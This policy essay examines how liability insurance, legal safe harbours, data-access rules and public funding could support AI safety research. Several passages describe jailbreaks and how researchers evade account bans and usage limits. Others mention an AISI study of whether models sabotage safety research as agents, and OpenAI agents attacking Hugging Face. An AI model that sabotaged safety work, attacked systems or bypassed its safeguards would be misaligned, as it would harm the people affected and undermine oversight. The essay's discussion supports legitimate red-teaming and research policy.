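The liability rule also affects whether insurers support safety research. Under negligence, an insurer can cut its costs by keeping the industry's standards low, because courts compare a company with its peers. A monopoly insurer might then avoid research that would raise the standard, or even oppose it. Trout therefore prefers strict liability. A mutual of AI developers would also give its members regular opportunities to agree to limit their safety work, as the government accused carmakers of doing with pollution controls. A legislature should therefore require the mutual to publish its safety research and let each member adopt new precautions before the others do.

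### The warning from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are much less hopeful about insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which draws on the record of cyber insurers. By Trout's account, they argue that insurers will find it very hard to compare the risks of different AI companies and will instead set prices by things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the industry it serves.

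An insurance premium based on size doesn't reward research. In the example of the mutual, the developer that made the discovery would cut its own expected claims from $20 million to $2 million. If the insurer could measure this reduction, it could lower the premium by $18 million. The discovery would then be worth $33 million to the developer, which would do the $25 million project itself. If the insurer couldn't measure the reduction, the discovery would be worth only $15 million to the developer.

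Cyber insurers have often relied on yearly questionnaires, which some customers answer inaccurately, by mistake or on purpose. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to use repeated technical tests instead and to lower premiums for companies that share the results. Such tests could reward real improvements if they measured risk and not just a company's skill at passing them.

Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers have other tools, such as refusing to cover a company that lacks a basic precaution. Cyber insurers did this to companies that didn't require a second proof of identity at login. Crude premiums based on size would also make rapid expansion more expensive, which might slow a race. Both measures could reduce harm, but refusing coverage spreads known precautions and size-based premiums reduce activity, so neither gives a developer much reason to discover anything new.

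He also points out that cyber insurers have coped well with large losses. In 2017, the year of the worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, they paid out only 32.4% of the premiums they collected. That shows they charged enough overall, which an insurer can do without knowing which customers are careful. A mutual run with the developers' own engineers might know more about which members are careful, and it would have an incentive to fund shared research even if it couldn't rank them. But it would still have to judge which projects were likely to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

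A government that tried Trout's plan could tell fairly early whether it was working by checking how much of the premium income went to research, whether outsiders could read the results, and whether a developer that became safer paid less than an equally large rival. If the insurer spent most of its money on lawyers and questionnaires, the mandate would be repeating the problems of the cyber insurance market.

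## Giving outside researchers access to commercial models and protection from lawsuits

Tax credits and insurance schemes mostly aim to get developers to do or fund more safety research. Academics and other outsiders could do more of it too if developers let them study commercial models without fear of being banned or sued. This would cost the government little, because many already have salaries and grants. Outsiders also have less reason than developers to avoid finding problems, because a university does not pay for the harm that a developer's model causes.

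### What a researcher needs from a developer

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe the obstacles they and other researchers met when testing commercial models. Their account suggests four main needs.

| Need | Example of its use | How a developer can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to make the model misbehave | Testing whether clever wording gets past the safeguards | Ban such tests in the terms of service |
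| A stable version | Repeating an experiment months later | Change or withdraw the model |
| Internal information | Comparing the model before and after safety training | Show users only the finished answers |
| Freedom to publish | Warning users and other developers | Close the account, or insist on approving the paper |

Even simple tests can require some internal information, and interpretability research needs much deeper access. For example, when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may have come from the model itself or from a separate filter that blocked the question. A researcher who sees only the refusal cannot tell which safeguard worked.

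Open-weight models meet most of these needs, since nobody can close the account of a researcher who has downloaded the model. In early 2024, most independent testing was on either Meta's open-weight Llama models or OpenAI's popular and powerful models. But researchers also want to study the closed models that millions of people use, and results from an open-weight model may not apply to closed ones.

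### Contracts, hacking law and copyright

Users of commercial models have to accept the developer's terms of service. When Longpre and colleagues wrote their paper, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A developer could respond to a breach by closing the account or suing. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public interest research.

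One of the accounts belonged to Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. He reported that Midjourney's image generator was reproducing copyrighted images. Midjourney banned him twice and added a warning about legal action to its terms. He opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too.

Hacking law is a second legal risk for researchers. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it has authorised, and many violations are also crimes. It is unclear how the act applies to a prompt that tricks a model. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking because of how it had tested ChatGPT.

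Copyright law adds a third legal risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and those works could include the software around an AI model. Researchers worried that a jailbreak might count as bypassing such a measure.

Some tests also produce material that is illegal to create, such as sexual images of children. Only the government can protect a researcher from prosecution, even if the developer has promised not to sue.

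### The copyright exemption that researchers did not get

Every three years the US government considers temporary exemptions from section 1201. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for one for research on bias in generative AI. A security industry group and several researchers who co-wrote the safe harbour paper supported him and asked for it to cover other harmful outputs too.

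In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the head of the office called the research socially important but recommended refusing the exemption. She concluded that the researchers' techniques probably did not violate section 1201.

| What researchers do | Why it is probably not illegal bypassing |
|---|---|
| Open a new account after a ban | They log in with valid details, so they do not defeat the login system |
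| Space out their requests, or send them from different internet addresses, to avoid usage limits | The limits do not control access to a copyrighted work |
| Write jailbreak prompts | The system processes them like any other prompt |

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed on one point. It thought a jailbreak could violate section 1201 if it made a model reveal hidden instructions from its developer, so NTIA supported an exemption.

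The office also found that an exemption would not solve the researchers' main problem, because developers could still close their accounts. It quoted the safe harbour paper, which made the same point about legal protection. The researchers did not name any project that anyone had abandoned because of section 1201, and the office found many published studies of commercial models that had gone ahead without apparent trouble. But published studies are poor evidence that nobody gave up, because abandoned projects do not produce papers. The record did include a jailbreaking study that left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main experiment, partly because Baidu kept suspending accounts.

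The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the Copyright Office's reasoning as good news, because researchers can now cite it if a developer threatens them under section 1201. I think that is right, although a court could disagree. The decision does not address contracts or hacking law, and the office suggested that Congress might want to act.

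The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Supporters of new ones had to send their first evidence by 7 December 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Researchers who want an AI exemption in this or a later round should keep records of projects they drop for fear of liability under section 1201, since the lack of such examples counted against them in 2024.

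### What security researchers won

People who look for security flaws in ordinary software have faced similar threats, and they now have better protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. Section 1201 has an exemption for such research. Many companies also publish rules for reporting flaws and promise not to sue anyone who follows them, and some pay rewards, known as bug bounties.

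Much AI safety research falls outside these protections. The Justice Department's definition covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", so it may not apply to a study showing that a model gives worse advice to women. The copyright exemption applies to a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or to a system whose owner has agreed to the test. A researcher can buy a router and take it apart at home, but can test a closed AI model only on the developer's computers. Each test also costs the developer money, which was one reason the Copyright Office had reservations about extending the exemption to other people's servers.

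### A safe harbour for safety research

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two voluntary commitments, one legal and one technical. Under the legal commitment, a developer would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules. It would treat their work as authorised under hacking law and waive any terms of service that prohibit it. Under the technical commitment, the developer would not penalise these researchers' accounts. If an automated system suspended a researcher by mistake, the developer would have to offer a transparent appeal and restore the account.

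In return, researchers would have to limit their tests to the systems listed in the rules, avoid harming users, and stop if they came across other people's private data. They would also have to report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, to give the developer time to fix them.

A criminal could claim to be a researcher, but would have to show afterwards that he had followed the rules, so somebody has to judge whether he acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question in their existing rules for security researchers. A promise not to sue on those terms gives little protection to someone with an embarrassing finding, because the company it embarrasses decides whether the promise applies.

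In 2025 Longpre, Klyman and others followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a plan for reporting flaws. Researchers would use a standard form, so that developers could reproduce and rank problems quickly. Each developer would run a reporting programme that covered safety as well as security and protected people who submitted reports. A shared system would pass reports on to everyone affected, which would be especially useful for AI because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Under ordinary bug reporting, the researcher might tell only one company.

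### Which developers protect safety research

In response to a draft of the safe harbour paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research", though the paper described the scope as unclear. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. An organisation that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work. The announcement listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but did not name any organisation that had adopted the safe harbour.

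The protection covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A bank could authorise tests of its own chatbot, for example, but probably not of the underlying model if it rents that from a developer. The announced commitments also do not include access to stable versions of a model or to its internals. They reduce the risk of testing a model's behaviour but do little to help interpretability research.

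### Europe's right to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring the largest online platforms and search engines to give data to approved researchers studying risks to society as a whole, such as interference in elections. Before the act, researchers depended on the platforms' voluntary schemes, which allowed only limited research, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

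National regulators vet the applicants. Researchers must disclose who funds the project and commit to publishing their results, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from Croatia's regulator, HAKOM. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes, go to mediation or appeal, as Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* explains. Platforms should also publish catalogues of their data, but researchers can ask for unlisted data.

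The scheme opened on 28 October 2025. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application made that day for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused it on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven tests, including those on data security and independence from commercial interests. The team could not prove that its members were university researchers, because it had sent documents in the wrong language.

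Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame, and they applied before regulators had published much of their guidance. But both are experienced academics, and one is a legal scholar. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start, which would be hard for a small department. They also warn that researchers may be unable to share sensitive data outside their team, which would prevent other academics from checking the results.

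In the nearly seven months to 19 May 2026, regulators across the EU received 49 applications for data access, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some concerned AI features. The Commission described the applications as still under assessment and did not mention any approvals. It has, however, enforced a related duty to share public data by fining X.

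The scheme will soon apply to a leading AI developer. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reported that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August. The label is odd, but Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that the act has no category for large AI services. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers might then request, for example, records of how often ChatGPT gives false information about elections. It is much less certain that a right to data would let them examine the model's internal states.

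### Who should decide, and how to prevent leaks

Developers can start a voluntary scheme within weeks, but they can also withdraw it when the findings become uncomfortable. Compulsory access is harder to withdraw, but Europe's experience suggests that it may be very slow. A government could combine the two approaches by requiring every large developer to protect good-faith testing of its public models, without advance approval, and reserving formal vetting for deeper access.

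| Access | Who approves it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a public model | Nobody in advance | Rules on conduct and reporting |
| Higher usage limits or weaker safeguards | A university or other independent body | Identity checks and records of use |
| Internal states of a closed model | A public body with technical staff | Work on secure computers, from which only results can leave |

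Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities and non-profits decide which researchers get access and take responsibility for any misuse by those they approve. The University of Michigan has acted as an intermediary in this way for research on Meta's social media data. A university knows its staff and has less of a stake in the results than the developer. But the developer should not choose which universities take part, because it could exclude its critics.

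The Copyright Office's 2024 decisions set a useful precedent for preventing leaks. Universities wanted to share the collections of copyrighted books and films they had built for computer analysis with researchers elsewhere. The office supported letting those researchers analyse a collection through a secure connection, but opposed sending them copies. A developer could likewise let researchers run experiments on a closed model without letting them download it.

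Records of use help catch misuse, but they can also show a developer what a critic is about to publish. The independent body should therefore keep the records and pass them on only if it suspects abuse.

### Researchers who need the developer's goodwill

Researchers who could lose their access to a model have a reason to choose harmless subjects. Longpre and colleagues report that some may prefer mild tests to more offensive or dangerous ones. They also report that people with contacts at a company seem to get into its access programme more easily. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, one of the team added that researchers may worry about their chances of being hired by the companies.

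This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, so it leaves out those who were too worried to start and cannot show how common the problem is.

Even a small risk of losing access to a model could keep a researcher from publishing a flaw in it. Suppose a university lab finds a serious flaw in a developer's model, and $1 million of the lab's work depends on that model. Publishing would be worth $50,000 to the lab in reputation and future grants. If there is a 10% chance that the developer would end the lab's access, publishing has an expected cost of $100,000, so the lab has reason to keep quiet. If an independent body controls access and the chance falls to 1%, the expected cost is $10,000 and the lab publishes.

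Commercial evaluators may be even more dependent on developers, because a developer can be both their customer and their only source of access to its models. A law requiring developers to hire evaluators would guarantee work for evaluators in general but not for any particular firm, so each firm would still have a reason to please its clients. A public body could reduce this pressure by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on developers.

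An access agreement should last for a fixed period and let the developer end it early only for a proven breach of the rules. The developer could comment on a paper and ask for a short delay while it fixes a flaw, but should not be able to block publication. The EU's condition that researchers commit to publishing helps, because a lab that has promised to publish finds it harder to withhold a bad result.

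### Signs that an access scheme is failing

An access scheme can fail because vetting is too slow, even if it eventually approves every applicant. If vetting takes four months and the developer replaces its model every six, a researcher has at most two months to study the model before it is out of date. Regulators should compare waiting times with how long each model stays in use, and require developers to keep old versions available until approved projects finish.

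Researchers who are refused access should be told why. The Irish regulator told Goanta and Iamnitchi which tests they had failed, so they could reapply with a stronger case. Developers' own access programmes have often not even told applicants that they were rejected. Receiving very few applications can also be a bad sign, because researchers may have decided that applying is not worth the effort.

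Informal pressure on researchers is harder to detect than a publication veto written into a contract. An outside auditor could ask researchers in confidence whether they had dropped a subject or softened a paper, and check whether developers close more accounts after critical findings than after favourable ones. The auditor could also compare results from researchers who need a developer's permission with results from those who do not. If those who need permission rarely find serious flaws, while the others regularly find them in similar models, the scheme is probably producing good publicity instead of research.

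## Public funding for research on large-scale models

Researchers who have permission to study a commercial model still need money for chips and staff. Companies will not cover the whole cost, because most of the benefit of safety research goes to others. Governments have therefore begun to pay for computers, tools, open models and researchers' time. They should choose what to fund based on the research question, because many safety questions do not need the largest models.

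### Which questions need a frontier model

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chatbots, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and found that each had a single pattern of internal activity that accompanied refusals of harmful requests. Suppressing the pattern made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The research required full access to the models' internals, but the models did not have to be the most capable available.

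Other questions concern abilities that small models lack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied whether models would sabotage safety research if they worked as agents inside an AI company. According to AI Tech Connect, AISI tested four models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, using a simulated company with 270 scenarios. A small model could not do the research well enough to sabotage it subtly, so its good behaviour would be no evidence of how a frontier model would behave.

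Many questions fall between these two. For example, to test whether a monitoring method gets weaker as models improve, a university can try it on a series of open-weight models of increasing size. It then needs a frontier model only for the final check.

Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones. In tests of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. At least for hacking, academics who can wait half a year can study abilities close to the frontier without asking a developer for access.

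Researchers still need hardware to run the model. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. A common type of AI chip holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes ten chips, and recording what happens inside it takes more.

### The cost of working at scale

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000. The median had risen from $14 a day in late March to over $600 by mid-August, when a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000, according to the investor Tunguz. Fortune (2026) describes the August figure as the cost of running AI agents, so it excludes the computing power for training experimental models.

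The average grant from the Alignment Project, a safety research fund led by AISI, is about £450,000, or $600,000. One OpenAI researcher's AI use for a year would use up an entire grant, which also has to pay salaries. In the early 2020s, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) capped its small computer science grants at the same $600,000, over up to three years. If a lab with such a grant had $50,000 a year left for computing after paying its staff, it could afford 21 days of AI a year at the OpenAI researcher's rate.

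This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models and much of its researchers' work is unrelated to safety. But a university without a discount would have to pay list prices.

Universities were short of computing power well before AI agents became a large expense. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers and found that most could use between one and eight chips at a time, for days or weeks. With more efficient settings, they trained a billion-parameter model on four chips in 18 days. A model that size is enough for some interpretability experiments, but it is hundreds of times smaller than the largest open-weight models.

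A single investigation of a frontier model can cost as much as a research grant. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the non-profit evaluator METR used about $400,000 of model credits to investigate, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI provided the credits for free.

Researchers' pay is the other large cost. Epoch AI estimates that AI researchers earn from about $50,000 a year as postdocs to over $30 million as stars at leading companies. Governments cannot match the top salaries, so to attract experienced researchers they have to offer something else, such as the freedom to publish or computing power that the researchers could not get at another university.

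### Shared computers

Governments have spent the most on shared computers, which any approved researcher can use.

| Scheme | Public budget | Capacity | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | $35 million over five years for operations | About 5,000 H100 chips in the pilot | Over 800 projects since 2024 |
| UK's Isambard-AI | £225 million to build | About 5,400 GH200 chips | Around 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users in its first year |
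| California's CalCompute | None | None | None; a plan is due by 1 January 2027 |

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and connects researchers with computing power, data and models from public centres and companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026), but NSF is making it permanent and has set up an operations centre in San Diego to run it with a partner in Texas. The budget is $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026), which covers management, training and support but not research or new hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR will therefore still depend on its partners' contributions. The campaign site California Compute puts NAIRR's capacity at an estimated 5,000 chips, which it calls insufficient for national research needs.

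Isambard-AI, in Bristol, opened in 2025. Its operators say in University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* that nobody could train a large language model from scratch in the UK before then. Users have since built models for Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, studied Alzheimer's disease with health service data, and trained cameras to spot sick cows. University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* lists AI safety among the uses but does not give its share, and reports that every call for applications was oversubscribed. AISI uses the machine for its safety work, according to University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants*.

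About 1,000 projects share 5,400 chips, an average of only five or six each. A newcomer can get up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. That is enough to run four or five chips continuously. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the allocation is worth $30,000, about the cost of 12 days of AI use by a median OpenAI researcher. It doesn't include money for staff.

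A 2026 call offered up to 1.4 million chip-hours, equivalent to 160 chips for a year, for subjects such as fusion, materials and medical research, according to ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*. An equally ambitious safety project would not have fitted those priorities. A government that wants shared computers to increase safety research should reserve some of the hours for it.

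Training a frontier model would be difficult even with all of Isambard-AI. The machine's advertised speed is 21 exaflops, or 2.1 × 10^19 calculations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take 55 days. But the advertised speed is for simplified arithmetic. If training reached a tenth of that speed, the run would take 18 months, and no one else could use the machine during that time. The UK government says it plans to spend £750 million on a larger national AI supercomputer.

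CalCompute shows that a public computing scheme can stall without funding. SB 53 provides for a 14-member consortium to design a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California. But California Legislature's *CA SB53* makes this provision operative "only upon an appropriation", and the state left the money out of its 2026 budget. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that an independent group then formed a consortium itself, with the state agency's approval. One group asked for donations on the funding site Manifund to write the report that the law calls for.

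### Tools and open models

A university that cannot afford the chips to load a large model can share a copy with other universities. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which NSF funded with $9 million in 2024, keeps large open-weight models running on public computers. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop and sends it to these computers, which run the model, read or change the internal values the researcher specified, and return the results. Many people can use the same copy in turn, so nobody has to pay for chips that sit idle between experiments.

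The service makes interpretability research much cheaper, but it covers only open-weight models. The same design could work for closed models if developers agreed or the law required it.

Most open-weight models come without their training data, so researchers can see what a model does but not where it learned the behaviour. OLMo, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, comes with its data, code and many intermediate versions saved during training. A researcher can find when a behaviour appeared and look at the text the model was trained on shortly before. The institute began with private money, but it trained early versions of OLMo partly on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland. In 2025 it won $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia to build open models for science.

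Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, is more purely a public project. It also comes with its data recipe, code and intermediate versions. The larger of its two models has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so this one took

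6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^24

calculations, about 6% of California's threshold. A model of this size is useful for studying how training data shapes behaviour. It is less useful for studying dangers that appear only in the most capable models.

### Grants for safety research

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme made its first awards, worth $10.9 million, in 2023. The programme was set up to support research on methods that could guarantee the safety of systems that learn from data, such as robots. Open Philanthropy provided part of the money. Canada launched an AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, of which C$27 million goes to a research programme run by CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics.

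The UK's Alignment Project is larger and more international. It started in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, and had £27 million by February 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 of all applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some came with computing power and advice from the institute's researchers.

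One grant went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, for a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them in plain language that people can follow. A second grant pays economists at Yale and MIT to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. These projects are exploratory, and companies have no obvious commercial reason to fund them.

The fund announced a second round for summer 2026, but its website, AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, now says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. At the average grant size, funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million. In October the government gave AISI a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, so the institute may have the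 money to fund more outside research if it chooses to.

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, takes a more specific approach. The idea is to write a mathematical model of the part of the world in which an AI system will act, and a precise statement of what counts as safe. The system has to supply a proof that its actions will stay within those limits, and a simple program checks it. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on the mathematical languages this requires, at universities including Oxford, York and Bristol.

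ARIA had also planned to build specialised AI systems to use these tools, and in 2025 it sought a single team for an £18 million award, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). In November 2025 it dropped that plan because general-purpose models were improving so quickly (ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). The programme now focuses on the tools, which will probably be used first in cybersecurity and chip design.

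### DARPA's earlier attempt at explainable AI

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems that could explain their decisions, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Most of the systems recognised images, answered questions about them or controlled simulated vehicles and game characters.

The programme tested explanations on people, which much of the earlier research had not done. In a 2021 retrospective, its manager David Gunning and three colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained themselves. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough, and they helped most when the AI was wrong. Some explanations took so much effort to understand that they made performance worse. The teams also released a public collection of software.

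The programme did not produce an accepted way to check whether an explanation is faithful. Slack and colleagues exposed this gap in 2020 by fooling two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. The programme also ended a year before ChatGPT appeared, and tools for explaining image recognition did not transfer easily to large language models.

The programme's longer-lasting effect may have come through the people it funded. It supported David Bau, then at MIT, in his work on what individual units in an image network respond to. He now leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets others study the internals of much larger language models. This came too late for a review in 2021 to count it as a result of the programme.

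The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, in partnership with NSF and the Commerce Department's AI centre. The plan set no budget or deadline for the programme. It also recommended a lasting organisation to run NAIRR, which led to the $35 million centre in San Diego. That award cannot pay for research, so it does not carry out the interpretability recommendation. The interpretability programme should count as public funding only when it has a budget and a list of funded teams.

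### Ways to allocate the money

A government can pay researchers before they start, pay only for results, or promise to buy a product that does not exist yet. A levy on developers can raise the money, but the government still needs one of these methods to spend it.

| Method | Who takes the risk of failure | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grants | The government | Early ideas with no clear measure of success | Researchers get paid whether or not they find anything |
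| Prizes | The competitors | A goal that judges can measure | Teams without savings cannot enter |
| Purchase commitments | The supplier | Turning a method into a service people use | Officials have to specify the product years ahead |
| Levy on developers | Depends on how the government spends it | A steady income that does not depend on yearly budgets | Companies may demand a say in how it is spent |

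Grants suit most interpretability research because nobody knows which method will work on frontier models, but their terms can exclude small teams. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears after progress reports, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Waiting a month for money is harder for a new non-profit than for a university.

Staged grants reduce the money lost when a funder chooses badly. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, gave two new AI labs about £8 million each in 2026 and held back the rest until an assessment in the autumn. This lets the funder stop a weak project early, but it also encourages researchers to choose work that will look good within months.

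DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, is a useful model for a prize. Organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and teams built AI systems to find and repair them. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and 18 real ones. This suggests that competitors learned more than how to find planted flaws. DARPA also gave each of the seven finalists $2 million before the final, so teams did not have to fund all their work themselves in the hope of winning.

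In a similar contest, teams could look for hidden harmful behaviour in altered copies of a model. A team with a 20% chance of winning a $10 million prize could justify spending up to $2 million. A company could take that risk, but most university labs could not without money in advance.

Purchase commitments give companies a reason to turn research into a reliable service. The UK government has promised to spend £150 million on new types of AI chip from start-ups and British firms. It could also promise to buy 500 safety inspections of models a year for five years, at $20,000 each, from the first company whose method passes a set test. If each inspection cost $5,000 to carry out, the contract would yield $37.5 million before research costs. A company with a 40% chance of success could justify spending $15 million on research, and taxpayers would pay nothing if every company failed. The promise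 would do little for basic research, because a supplier must be fairly confident that a product is possible.

A levy could raise far more than any of the grant schemes. If five developers each spent $5 billion a year on research and development, a 1% levy would bring in $250 million, about seven times the Alignment Project's total. California officials have recommended helping to fund CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organisations. This would penalise companies that buy more thorough checks, which a charge on revenue or total research spending would avoid.

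The UK already has a comparable levy on gambling companies. Since April 2025 they have had to pay up to 1.1% of their gross gambling earnings, and a fifth of the money goes to research, which UKRI manages. Before that they donated voluntarily, and many academics refused the money because of its source. In AI, voluntary contributions are still small. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, reported just over $5 million for 11 projects.

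### Could public money do harm or make no difference?

Funding for safety research can also make AI more capable. One Alignment Project grant supports work at Stanford on a more predictable way of training models, and the researchers will test whether it speeds up training and improves performance. Faster training would help every developer, including reckless ones. The UK has also confirmed £40 million for a lab to work on false statements, unreliable memory and unpredictable reasoning (UK government). These are safety problems that companies already have strong commercial reasons to fix.

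A funder could ask reviewers to score each proposal separately for its likely effect on safety and on capability, and give priority to work that helps mainly with safety. This would exclude some good projects, because researchers often cannot tell in advance which of the two their work will help more. The risk of advancing capability is greater for large sums spent on general AI research than for a £450,000 study of how to monitor a model.

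Public money may also replace private money. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in defence spending to separate cause from effect, and found the opposite in rich countries, where a 10% rise in publicly funded research led to a 5% or 6% rise in privately funded research. Most of that work was ordinary industrial research, though, and a company might find it easier to cut a safety team that brings in no revenue. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* puts OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project at $7.5 million. That is at most about 0.15% of OpenAI's reported research and development spending in 2024, so even a modest cut in the company's own safety work would outweigh it.

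The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much of the increase in American public research spending went into higher pay for scientists, because their number could not grow quickly. AI safety has so few researchers that a sudden large fund might mostly raise their salaries. Part of the money should therefore go to doctoral students and to people moving into the field from areas such as mathematics or security.

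Industry can influence publicly funded research without choosing the projects. OpenAI said its contribution to the Alignment Project would not affect the selection of projects, which AISI oversees. But companies also donate credits that researchers can spend only on the donor's models. The UK's October package of about £600 million included up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for biosecurity (Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026)). Credits steer researchers towards the donors' products, and the donors may be able to see how researchers use them. METR's investigation was more awkward because the company under investigation supplied the credits, and METR used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. A public fund that bought credits from several companies and distributed them itself would give researchers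 more independence.

The most difficult problem is that public funding moves more slowly than AI development. ARIA published the original plan for Safeguarded AI in early 2024 and had to abandon part of it less than two years later. The Alignment Project announced its first grants seven months after its launch, and developers released several new models in that time. Research that depends on one version of a model may be out of date before the first payment arrives.

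Delay matters less for tools, datasets and trained people, which outlast any one model. ARIA kept the tools and dropped the part that commercial progress had overtaken, which was better than finishing a plan that no longer made sense. For urgent questions, a funder could keep a reserve and decide on small grants within two weeks.

### Tests of success

It is more important to know what would have happened without free computing power than to count its users and projects, which only shows that people want it. ARIA considers this when selecting programmes, which must aim for something "unlikely to be achieved" without its help, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*. A funder also needs to check afterwards whether that prediction was right.

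The Alignment Project could estimate how many successful projects its funding added by tracking the 41 shortlisted projects it rejected. For example, if 50 of the 60 funded projects produced useful results, and 15 of the 41 rejected ones found other money and also succeeded, the same rate would imply that about 22 of the funded projects would have succeeded anyway. The fund would then have added 28 successful projects at about £960,000 each, rather than 50 at £540,000 each. The fairest comparison is between projects just above and just below the cut-off, because the funded projects were probably better to begin with and might have found other money more easily.

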